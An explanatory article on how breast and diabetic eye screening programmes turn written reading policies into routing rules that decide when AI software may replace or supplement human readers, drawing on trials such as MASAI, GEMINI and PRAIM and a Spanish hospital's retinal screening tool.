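# Turning clinical policy into human-AI workflows for screening programmes

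## How screening programmes decide who looks at each case

A screening programme offers a test to people who have no symptoms, so that doctors can find a disease while treatment still has a good chance of helping. Under the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC evidence review process*, a programme is expected to keep a list of everyone eligible and approach them proactively. Many programmes work from images. An X-ray of the breast (a mammogram) can show a cancer before anyone can feel a lump, and a photograph of the back of the eye can show diabetic damage to the retina before sight begins to fail. Every programme has a reading policy, a set of written rules about who examines each image and decides what happens next. Software based on artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the examining, so programmes have to decide which cases still need a person, and write those rules precisely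 enough for a computer to carry out.

### A search through normal cases

*NHS screening explained*, the NHS's public guide, compares screening to a sieve. Most people pass through it. The few who remain have a higher chance of having the disease, and the programme offers them further tests that show whether they have it. Screening can produce a false positive, where someone without the disease gets a positive result, or a false negative, where someone with the disease gets a negative result.

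Few of the people screened have the disease. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English breast programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000. In England, a reader (a trained person who examines screening images) must report at least 4,000 screening cases a year. At the programme's detection rate, about 36 of those cases will contain a cancer that screening finds. Nearly all the rest are normal, which is why handing some of the reading to software is attractive. The imbalance also makes overall accuracy useless as a measure, because a reader who called every mammogram normal would be right about 99 times in 100.

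### One mammogram

In England's breast screening programme, two readers assess each woman's mammograms. The first, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, compares them with any earlier ones and records an opinion on whether they are normal or she should be recalled for more tests. The second reader then does the same. The programme's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires this double reading but makes blind reading, in which the second reader does not see the first opinion, optional. Even when a service turns on blind reading, the paperwork may reveal the first opinion. Most European countries also use two readers, while programmes in the United States typically use one.

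If both readers call the images normal, the woman gets a normal result and another invitation in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. If both readers want to recall her, some services do so straight away, while others send every proposed recall to arbitration, so a third reader can overrule the first two. The guidance strongly advises services that recall too many women to arbitrate every recall. An arbitrator can cancel an unnecessary recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, because cases that both call normal do not go to arbitration. Both practices are common. Of the five UK services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three arbitrated disagreements only and two arbitrated all recalls. Only one of the five kept its readers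 from seeing each other's decisions.

So the same pair of opinions from two readers can guarantee a recall in one town but still allow a normal result letter in another. Anyone who replaces one reader with software has to know which of the two rules applies.

Norway has a more formal version, in which each reader scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting of two or three radiologists. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that 7.2% of examinations in 2024 went to a meeting and 3.2% ended in recall, so more than half of the women whose cases were discussed got a normal result. The median read takes 25 seconds, while Hovda, Holen and Hofvind put the assessment after a recall at an hour of a radiologist's work.

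### One retinal photograph

In diabetic eye screening, how much further human attention a case gets depends on what the previous person saw. At an English screening visit, staff take two photographs of the back of the eye, one centred on the macula (the part of the retina used for fine vision) and one on the optic disc, where the nerve enters. A primary grader looks at every set and ticks any signs of damage on a form, and grading software uses fixed rules to turn the ticks into a grade. R0 means no retinopathy, R1 means early "background" changes, R2 means more serious changes that come before new blood vessels grow, and R3 means new vessels have grown. M1 means disease at the macula, and M0 means none. U means a photograph is too poor to grade.

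*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway in which nine in ten of the image sets that the primary grader marks R0 receive no further grading. A secondary grader, who cannot see the primary grade, examines the remaining tenth as a quality check, and also examines every set that showed any disease or was ungradable.

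Suppose the primary grader marks a few microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and the software returns R1. The secondary grader counts nine blot haemorrhages, and eight are enough for R2. Because the grades disagree, the photographs go to an arbitration grader, who can see both grades and makes the final decision. If the final grade is R2, the current grading definitions (*NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, 2025) send lower-risk cases first to digital surveillance, where staff take additional images and monitor the patient, and higher-risk cases always to a hospital eye service. Possible urgent referrals and ungradable images go to another grader, the referral outcome grader. Some programmes skip arbitration when the only dispute is between R0 and R1, since neither grade leads to a referral, and *Diabetic eye screening* gives these programmes separate guidelines for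 monitoring grading quality.

In England, one person can, and usually does, close a normal retinal case, whereas closing a mammogram takes more than one person. Replacing a reader with AI is therefore a much bigger step in the eye programme, because the primary grader is often the only person who looks at the case.

### Measuring a programme on 10,000 people

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, worked with records from ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021. Scaled down to 10,000 examinations, with one woman to each, the results of ordinary double reading look like this:

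| | Cancer | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 59 | 264 | 323 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,659 | 9,677 |
| Total | 77 | 9,923 | 10,000 |

The 18 are cancers that came to light within two years of the screening. (For simplicity they all sit in the "not recalled" row, although some belonged to women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared.) Six measures come out of the table:

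- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the programme catches: 59 of 77, or 77%. Machine-learning papers often call this "recall", which in screening means something else.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the programme leaves alone: 9,659 of 9,923, or 97.3%.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, here 5.9.
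- The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who gets called back: 323 of 10,000, or 3.2%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled people who have the disease: 59 of 323, or 18%.
- The false omission rate is the share of cases closed as normal that in fact have the disease: 18 of 9,677, or 0.19%, which is about one in 540.

Low prevalence lowers the last two. Four out of five recalled women in the table did not have cancer, despite a specificity of 97.3%, because 2.7% of 9,923 healthy women is still more than the 59 ill ones. England does somewhat better. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports 68,664 women referred for further checks in 2023/24 and 16,677 cancers found, which gives a positive predictive value of 24%.

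The false omission rate needs even more care. If the Norwegian programme had sent all 10,000 women a normal letter without looking at any images, the rate would have been 77 in 10,000, or 0.77%. The rate can therefore be well under 1% even with no screening, so the useful comparison is with that baseline.

### Interval cancers

A programme can calculate its recall rate, detection rate and positive predictive value as soon as the recalled women have had their tests. The other three measures depend on the 18 women in the bottom row, whom nobody can identify on the day of screening. Most of them will later be diagnosed with interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

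Counting interval cancers takes as long as the gap between screens. The English programme's guidance on interval cancers, also titled *Breast screening* (2024), sets the window at 36 months after a normal result. Norway invites women every two years and counts for 24 months. A programme that changes its reading policy will see the effect on recalls almost at once, but it will see the full effect on interval cancers only after the window has closed.

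An interval cancer also doesn't necessarily mean that a reader made a mistake. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened in England have one. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammogram, they see no cancer in about 80% of cases. In another 13% the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have caught the cancer. The 77% sensitivity in the Norwegian table counts all three kinds as misses, so it understates how well readers detect visible cancers.

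A short follow-up period can also make readers look more accurate than they are, because some tumours present at one screening cause no symptoms and are found only at the next. The five UK services had 876 screen-detected cancers, 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the following screen. The readers' sensitivity was 72% if only the interval cancers count as missed, and 44% if the next-screen cancers are included. Neither is the true value, since an unknown number of those 789 tumours did not yet exist at the first screening. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its follow-up period.

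### AI scores and operating points

Software for reading mammograms returns a score rather than a result of "cancer" or "normal". *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined one commercial product that gives each breast a score from 0 to 100 and marks the suspicious area on the image if the score is 10 or higher. To turn the score into an action, a programme has to pick a threshold, called the operating point, above which a case counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The operating point is one point on the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against specificity at every possible threshold.

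The Norwegian data show the size of the trade. Hovda and colleagues ran a commercial AI system over the million stored examinations and counted the cancers among those with the highest scores. Per 10,000 examinations, with 77 cancers among them:

| Share flagged as suspicious | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39 | 61 | 38 |
| Top 2% | 47 | 153 | 29 |
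| Top 3% | 51 | 249 | 25 |
| Top 10% | 61 | 939 | 15 |

(Because of rounding, some rows come to 76.) Moving the threshold from the top 1% to the top 2% flags eight or nine more cancers, with about 11 false alarms for each. Moving it from the top 3% to the top 10% flags ten more, with nearly 70 false alarms for each. Martiniussen and colleagues, using a cut-off at the top 5%, likewise found that slightly under 90% of flagged mammograms showed no cancer. The cancers the software misses only partly overlap with those the readers miss. The top 10% contained 38% of the interval cancers, which double reading had not caught. However, all of these results come from software scoring old images, and no radiologist had the scores to act on.

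Programmes can also use thresholds to pick out normal cases. The system in the Norwegian study has a separate score for this, and cases left unclassified by both scores go to radiologists. If a programme had used that score to label the lowest half of examinations normal, 21 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers would have been among them. The number would have been 107 at the lowest 70% and 423 at the lowest 90%.

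No formula can pick the right threshold, because a missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Macdonald and colleagues call the choice a finely balanced clinical decision that depends on where the software sits in the workflow. If a human grader checks every case the software flags, a false alarm takes some reading time and the grader can overturn it. If the flag leads straight to a hospital referral, a false alarm puts a patient through an anxious and unnecessary appointment. A routing rule, which is a reading policy written so that software can execute it, therefore has to specify both the threshold and what happens to cases on either side of it.

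### Four views on how much AI may decide

Researchers have already tried many such arrangements. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies in which AI acted as an independent second reader, sorted cases by how many people should read them, or marked the image for a radiologist to consider. People disagree about how much the software should be allowed to decide without a person, and there are four main views.

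One proposal is that a person should read every image, whatever AI contributes. Another, known as rule-out, is that AI may close the lowest-scoring cases as normal without a person reading them, while people read the rest. Under a third, learned deferral, a system trained on past cases would predict whether AI or a person will judge a new case better, and send it accordingly. The most far-reaching proposal is that AI should issue the first result for everyone, and people should become involved only after that.

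## How a written policy becomes a routing rule

People who follow a written policy fill its gaps with common sense. If the policy requires two readers for every mammogram, staff will work out what to do with a blurred image or a woman with breast implants. Software needs an instruction for each of these cases.

The same problem arises across medicine. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* describes the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as largely "if–then" statements in ordinary language, which software cannot run directly. A good translation is faithful to the source, and each line of its logic can be traced to the original sentence. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* reports that the work requires clinical experts, knowledge engineers and software engineers, and passes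 through four stages from free text to formal rules. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* describes a similar process that moves from flowcharts to human-readable rules and then to software.

A decision table is a good intermediate form for a reading policy because a clinician can check it and a computer can run it. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) explains the standard layout, in which the columns hold the facts and the result, and each row is one rule. To build a table, a programme lists the facts and the permitted actions, then adds the exclusions, the clauses that no AI score may override, and the adjustable thresholds. It then decides what happens when the AI fails and checks that every case gets exactly one next step.

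### Facts and actions

A rule can use only the facts that exist when it runs. For a mammogram, the main ones are the AI score, if there is one, and the opinions of the first and second readers, which arrive at different times. In the London trial reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screening, while the first reader typically reached the images after two days. A rule can therefore use the score to help decide how many people should read a case.

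The facts a routing rule uses also have to be in a computer. Eight of the nine services that the London team interviewed used paper worksheets to track which reading step came next. The national screening software could not record AI results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, but the AI did not supply one.

The possible actions are to close the case as normal, send it to one reader, send it to two, send it to arbitration, or recall the woman.

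### Exclusions and missing scores

Every AI product has images it cannot process. Google's system, which the London services tested, excludes women with implants, examinations with missing or extra views, images below a minimum size, and cases that the first reader has marked for repeat imaging because the pictures are poor. The last exclusion depends on a person having already looked at the images, so a programme that wants AI to close cases that no person has read would need another way to catch poor images.

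de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran a different product in the Aberdeen screening service, in a study called GEMINI. The software excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received. Another 4,992 women's images, nearly three in ten, never reached it, because an old coding error ended staff computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two people were reading every woman's mammograms anyway, so the fault did not disrupt her screening. A service that had already cut its second readers would have had to find people for those reads at short notice.

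The table therefore needs a row for cases that have no score for any reason. If the software stored a missing score as zero, it would look as though the AI had judged the case very unlikely to be cancer. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend checking an AI system's input images and its results. When a check fails, the system should withhold the result, assign the case to a suitable clinician and log the reason in the patient's record. They also want hospitals to track how many cases return to clinicians this way, since each one adds to someone's workload.

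### Clauses that no threshold may override

Some clauses hold whatever the AI score. These hard clauses may come from law, national guidance or clinical judgement, and their exact wording decides which workflows a programme can use. Here are three that sound alike, each as a line in a decision table:

| Wording | If | Next step | Still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person reads every image" | Nobody has read the images | One read | AI in place of the second reader |
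| "Two qualified readers read every image" | Fewer than two qualified readers have read the images | Another read | AI that marks suspicious areas for both readers |
| "No recall without human agreement" | AI flags the case and no person has agreed to recall | Arbitration | AI that closes low-scoring cases unread |

A policy that "a person reads every image" does not specify who decides which women to recall. A service could follow it and still recall every woman the AI flags, even when the reader saw nothing wrong.

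The effect of requiring "two qualified readers" depends on who can qualify. If AI can qualify, a programme can use it as one of the two readers and halve the human reading. If only people can qualify, AI can supplement their readings but not replace any of them. The English breast screening programme requires human readers, so using AI as the second reader there would mean changing the national guidelines.

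The policy "no recall without human agreement" protects healthy women from AI false alarms, but it doesn't help a woman whose cancer gets a low score. "Agreement" is also ambiguous. Sossavi and colleagues note that in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, women with the top 1% of AI scores were recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. A programme could call that human agreement, although recall is the default and the radiologist has to object to prevent it.

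One workflow satisfies all three wordings. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result, and any case that either of them found suspicious went to a consensus meeting. A top AI score of 10 also sent a case to this meeting, but only people could decide to recall a woman. This workflow doesn't reduce the number of reads.

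### Adjustable thresholds

Thresholds belong outside the rows, as named settings, so that a programme can change them without rewriting its policy. It will probably need to change them. The London team set its first thresholds on images from around 2016 and ran the software in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

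The team had set two limits in advance. The AI could flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the usual level. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds. At one service, the AI then flagged 6.7% of women, compared with 4.7% for the first readers, which just met the first limit. At the other, it still flagged 10%, also compared with 4.7%. A programme can use limits like these to see when a threshold needs attention, but the best threshold depends on how the programme weighs missed cancers, false alarms and reading time.

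### One next step for every case

The table below is a complete routing rule for a service that arbitrates only disagreements. AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both find no reason for recall. T is the threshold. An arbitrator's decision is final.

| Row | First reader | AI score | Second reader | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has not read | Any or none | Any | First read |
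| 2 | Normal | Below T | Has not read | Close |
| 3 | Normal | T or above | Has not read | Second read |
| 4 | Normal | None | Has not read | Second read |
| 5 | Recall | Any or none | Has not read | Second read |
| 6 | Normal | Any or none | Normal | Close |
| 7 | Normal or recall | Any or none | The opposite | Arbitration |
| 8 | Recall | Any or none | Recall | Recall |

Only row 2 reduces anyone's work. If its result were "second read", the table would describe ordinary double reading.

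Each of the three facts has three possible values, which makes 27 combinations, and every combination fits exactly one row. Without row 4, a woman with implants whom the first reader called normal would have no next step. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* calls this error a missing rule. Rules can also overlap. Suppose someone adds a row that sends all women with implants to a second reader, and the software gives one of them a low score by mistake. Row 2 would close her case, while the new row would send it to a second reader.

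*Semantic DMN* (2018) describes three ways for a table to handle overlapping rows. It can forbid them, allow them only where they give the same result, or rank the results so that the highest-ranked one wins. Ranking suits hard clauses. If "second read" outranks "close", a case that fits both rows gets more human attention, and if "arbitration" outranks "recall", no woman is recalled on an AI score alone. Some tables use the first row that fits, but the standard treats that as bad practice, and a new row pasted in the wrong place could change whose images get read.

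Passing this check does not make a table safe. A table that closed every case unread would pass too.

### An example with 10,000 screens

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and the AI cannot process 1,000 of the examinations. Under the routing rule above, suppose the AI and the first reader agree on no recall in 7,650 of the other 9,000. Alternatively, the programme could let AI close the lower-scoring half of the 9,000 unread and have two people read everything else. The figures are illustrative and leave out arbitration:

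| | Double reading | AI as second reader when both see no reason for recall | AI closes half of eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reads | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Second reads | 10,000 | 2,350 | 5,500 |
| Total reads | 20,000 | 12,350 | 11,000 |
| Saving | – | 38% | 45% |
| Cases nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |

The savings differ by only seven percentage points, but in the last column nobody looks at the images of 4,500 women. Closing a case unread saves two reads, while replacing the second reader saves one, so AI would have to close 3,825 cases unread to match the 38% saving.

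The exclusions lower the overall savings, which would be 42.5% and 50% among the 9,000 eligible women alone. A programme that plans its staffing from a study of eligible cases will therefore have too few readers.

Extra arbitration offsets part of the saving in reading time. In a simulation by the London trial team, which used AI as the second reader on older images from five UK services, reads before arbitration fell by 46.4% but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, and total reading time fell by 32.1%. The published totals imply that the simulation counted each arbitration read as five ordinary reads. At that rate, every 100 extra arbitration reads in the 10,000-woman example would add the equivalent of 500 ordinary reads and reduce the saving by 2.5 percentage points.

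In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues tested almost the same routing rule on real cases. They ran the AI in the background during ordinary double reading, then calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed on no recall. Human reads, including arbitration, would have fallen by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, with no loss of the cancers that double reading found. They also tested letting the AI replace the second reader when it and the first reader agreed on a recall. With a stricter threshold for flagging cases, that version would have cut human reads by 44% but missed one cancer.

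The main workflow added a safety net in which senior readers looked again if the AI flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled. This part ran live and sent 1,345 examinations for review, which led to 55 recalls and 11 more cancers detected. The overall saving fell to 31% if one person did the extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three. A written policy can easily omit the size of the review panel, yet here it changed the saving by 12 percentage points. The simulated parts assume that people would read just as well if they knew the AI was replacing a colleague.

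### Classes of integration

Sossavi and colleagues sorted the workflows in their 13 studies into classes, according to what the AI may do. The table merges the versions with one and two human readers:

| Class | What happens | Change in initial reads | Change in arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader with arbitration | AI replaces one reader, and a person settles disagreements | −23% to −50% | −21% to +305% |
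| Independent reader, either positive | AI replaces one reader, and either can trigger a recall | −50% | No arbitration step |
| Decision support | AI marks the images, and people decide | None | None in the one study that measured it |
| Gatekeeper | AI closes the lowest scores, and people read the rest | −19% to −49% | −28% in one study |
| Decision referral | AI closes the lowest scores and recalls the highest, and people read the middle | −63% to −70% | −29% in one study |
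| Risk allocation | AI decides whether one or two people read each case | −44% | About the same |
| AI only | Nobody reads | −100% | – |

(For three of the gatekeeper and decision-referral studies, the figure for reads is the share of examinations that AI closed.)

The two kinds of independent reader differ only in what happens when the AI and the person disagree: one sends the case to arbitration, and the other recalls the woman. In a German simulation, the second rule, called "either positive", nearly doubled recalls, from 13.4% to 25.4%. The 25.4% is an upper bound because the simulation left out the consensus meeting, which would have cancelled some recalls.

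Sossavi and colleagues conclude that every study in which AI closed low-risk cases saved at least 40% of reads. Their table includes an exception, an American simulation by Yala and colleagues in which AI closed only 19% of cases.

They also recorded where each study's threshold came from:

| Source of the threshold | Studies |
|---|---|
| Fixed on data from outside the study | 4 |
| The vendor's default | 3 |
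| Chosen to hit a target | 2 |
| Fixed on the study's own validation data | 1 |
| Tuned on the test data | 1 |
| No threshold, because AI only marked images | 2 |

Studies chose their cut-offs to meet quite different targets. Dahlblom and colleagues, in Malmö, picked a score that would close about half of all examinations. Yala and colleagues looked for a cut-off that kept every cancer the radiologists had found in their validation data, and accepted whatever saving resulted.

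A Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues shows how much the choice of threshold matters when nothing else changes. With a threshold that matched the readers' sensitivity, arbitration rose by 78% and recalls rose from 2.7% to 3.4%. With one that matched their specificity, arbitration rose by 38% and recalls stayed level. The programme found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women with the first threshold and 5.1 with the second, compared with 5.7 under double reading.

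The record also affects how much the pooled results can prove. In the three classes where AI sorts the cases, detection was almost equal to double reading, and the studies agreed closely. Sossavi and colleagues explain that each study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity, which partly produced the agreement. In the study that tuned its threshold on its own test data, the software probably performed better than it would on new cases.

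### A Spanish hospital's own tool

The University Hospital of Navarre built an AI tool around an eye-screening protocol it had been using since 2015. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol and the tool, called NaIA-RD. Patients with type 2 diabetes come once a year. A nurse photographs each eye, usually twice, and measures the pressure inside it. One of four trained general practitioners (GPs) grades the photographs and refers anyone who has more than mild retinopathy or whose photographs are too poor to grade. An ophthalmologist reviews the referrals and decides who needs an examination in person.

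When eye pressure is high, the nurse refers the patient straight to the ophthalmologist. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024, preprint) explains that raised pressure usually leaves no sign in a photograph. A normal image must therefore not cancel the referral.

The team visited staff at the screening sites, drew the process as a flowchart and checked it against hospital records. Practice was looser than the protocol. Nurses often took extra photographs in difficult cases, and a third of the stored images were collages of other images.

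The hospital wanted a tool that worked with its existing patients, cameras and records, and that scored image quality as well as disease. The team compared six commercial products with European safety certification, and none fully supported the hospital's patients and way of taking images. Few could pass data to its record system, and those that could lacked a detailed quality score. But the team relied on public information and did not contact vendors, so one of the products might have been adapted to meet the hospital's needs.

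NaIA-RD uses three neural networks. One picks out the photograph centred on the macula and the one centred on the optic disc, and ignores the rest. Another judges whether the macula photograph is good enough to grade, and the last looks for more than mild retinopathy in both. A component called the Orchestrator then applies a small decision table to each eye:

| Retinopathy in macula photograph | Retinopathy in disc photograph | Macula photograph gradable | Proposal |
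|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Refer |
| Any | Yes | Any | Refer |
| Any | Any | No | Refer |
| No | No | Yes | Do not refer |

The first three rows can overlap without harm because they all give the same result. The row for image quality is essential. Without it, the tool would propose no referral when the disease network returns a negative result only because the retina is barely visible.

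The team set the disease threshold at a probability of 0.1, which gave the best average of sensitivity and specificity on its validation images. They worried that clinicians would find it odd to refer someone at "10%", so the tool rescales its scores so that the cut-off appears as 0.5. For a probability p above 0.1, the displayed score is 0.5 × (1 + (p − 0.1) / 0.9). A probability of 0.55 appears as 0.75, so a GP who read the displayed score as a probability would overestimate the risk.

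The protocol did not change when the tool went live in July 2020. The GPs see the tool's proposal before they look at the photographs, and they still decide every case. Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the share of screened patients who went on to an examination in person rose from 3.1% to 4.7%, while the GPs referred 13.3% fewer, which suggests that referrals became better targeted. But there was no control group, and image quality also changed a great deal over the period, so the tool may not explain all of the change. The GPs also used the tool differently, as one accepted 23% of its proposals to refer and another accepted 87%.

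In 2020 and 2021 the share of ungradable cases jumped, reaching 20.9%, and the tool recommended referring about 35% of all patients. Instead of following these recommendations, the GPs looked for disease in photographs they would once have rejected as too poor, which spared the ophthalmologists many referrals. The clause "Refer anyone whose photographs are ungradable" contained an adjustable threshold, because it left open how bad a photograph has to be. The preprint concludes that hospitals should be able to adjust such thresholds to local needs, which works only if a tool scores disease and image quality separately.

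Pinto and colleagues believe that NaIA-RD could safely replace the GPs. They estimate that the number of times anyone has to view a patient's images would fall from 26,318 to 6,125, although the ophthalmologists would receive 1.84 times as many referrals. Their main evidence is that the GPs referred only 180 patients against the tool's advice. The ophthalmologists found moderate retinopathy in two of these patients and graded one more as severe, which the team put down to a data error. But the GPs were a weak check, because in a sample of 122 decisions from before the tool arrived, they had caught only 43% of the patients whom a panel of ophthalmologists would have referred. No ophthalmologist looked at the photographs when neither the tool nor the GP found anything.

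## The case for having a person read every image

Supporters of this view accept that AI reads mammograms well, and most want it to take over some of the work. They require that a trained person look at every woman's images and that people decide whom to recall. Within those limits, AI can add a reading to those of two radiologists, replace the second reader, or determine whether a case gets one reader or two.

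Lång, Josefsson and colleagues argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that leaving the final decision to radiologists limits false alarms and meets existing medical and legal requirements, while the law and ethics of letting AI read alone remain uncertain. Vejborg (2026), who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, gives another reason in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. Radiologists in the region can compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, but the region's software has only the new images.

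Adding AI as a third reader can find more cancers, but it doesn't save radiologists any work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists plus AI outperformed conventional reading. Programmes short of radiologists have more use for an arrangement that removes a human reading. The best test of such an arrangement is MASAI, Lång and colleagues' Swedish trial.

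### How MASAI chose between one reader and two

The trial covered four screening sites in southwest Sweden, and 16 radiologists at one hospital unit did all the reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software returned no score, the examination went through ordinary double reading.

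The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Lower-scoring cases had no marks, because the designers worried that too many marks would distract the radiologists and cause false alarms. The software also flagged the women with the top 1% of scores, and the radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could take any difficult case to a consensus meeting.

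Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

Their interim analysis gives results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per case | AI marks | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
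|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | No | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | Yes | 208 | 14 |
| None | 306 | 2 | No | 0 | – |

The scale should have given about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7% received it, so even more women than planned had a single reader.

The radiologists did not always follow the AI. It flagged 490 women as being in the top 1%, and they recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, so either most of the flagged cases looked like obvious false positives or the radiologists often disregarded the instruction.

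### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray, and neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. The trial had no exclusion criteria, and only 0.2% of the first 80,000 women opted out, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally attend.

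Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the full trial, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
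| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer reads, including those at consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, the reduction in the interim analysis would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of reading.

The trial mainly tested whether reading most mammograms only once would lead to more missed cancers. Its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% above the control group's. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

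The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new method passed because the upper end was below 1.20. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the control group's rate, 18% more would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

Passing the test does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the rates imply roughly 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Nor does it show that the two methods are equal. Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. A programme that weighed them differently, and would tolerate an increase of only 10%, could not rely on this result.

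The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had fallen to 1.55 per 1,000 but detection had stayed at 5.0, sensitivity would have been about 76% (5.0 out of 6.55) rather than 80.5%.

How much those extra cancers matter depends on how they would have developed undetected. Some tumours would never have made the woman ill, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. In the interim analysis, screening with AI found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and 184 invasive cancers. Screening without AI found 38 in situ and 165 invasive cancers.

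Other figures suggest that AI led to earlier diagnosis of some dangerous tumours. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the control group. Of these, 38 in the AI group and 48 in the control group were at stage T2 or above, which usually means a tumour larger than two centimetres. They report these figures descriptively, without a statistical test. Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

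MASAI also tested several changes at once. Radiologists in the AI group had the score, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%, so nobody can tell which of these helped them find the additional cancers. The trial used one brand of X-ray machine and one AI product, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A service with less experienced readers might not be able to move to one reader per case as safely.

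### Germany's voluntary rollout

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large but gives weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 screenings at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI software called Vara. Two radiologists read every case, whether or not they used Vara. If either found a case suspicious, it went to a conference that included a head radiologist.

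The software put a "normal" tag on the 57% of cases it rated least suspicious, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before opening the images. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% of cases it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read such a case without help. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the location of the finding and a prompt to reconsider.

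In the AI group of 260,739 women, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected. The normal tag was also sometimes wrong, as radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women in the AI group whose cases carried it.

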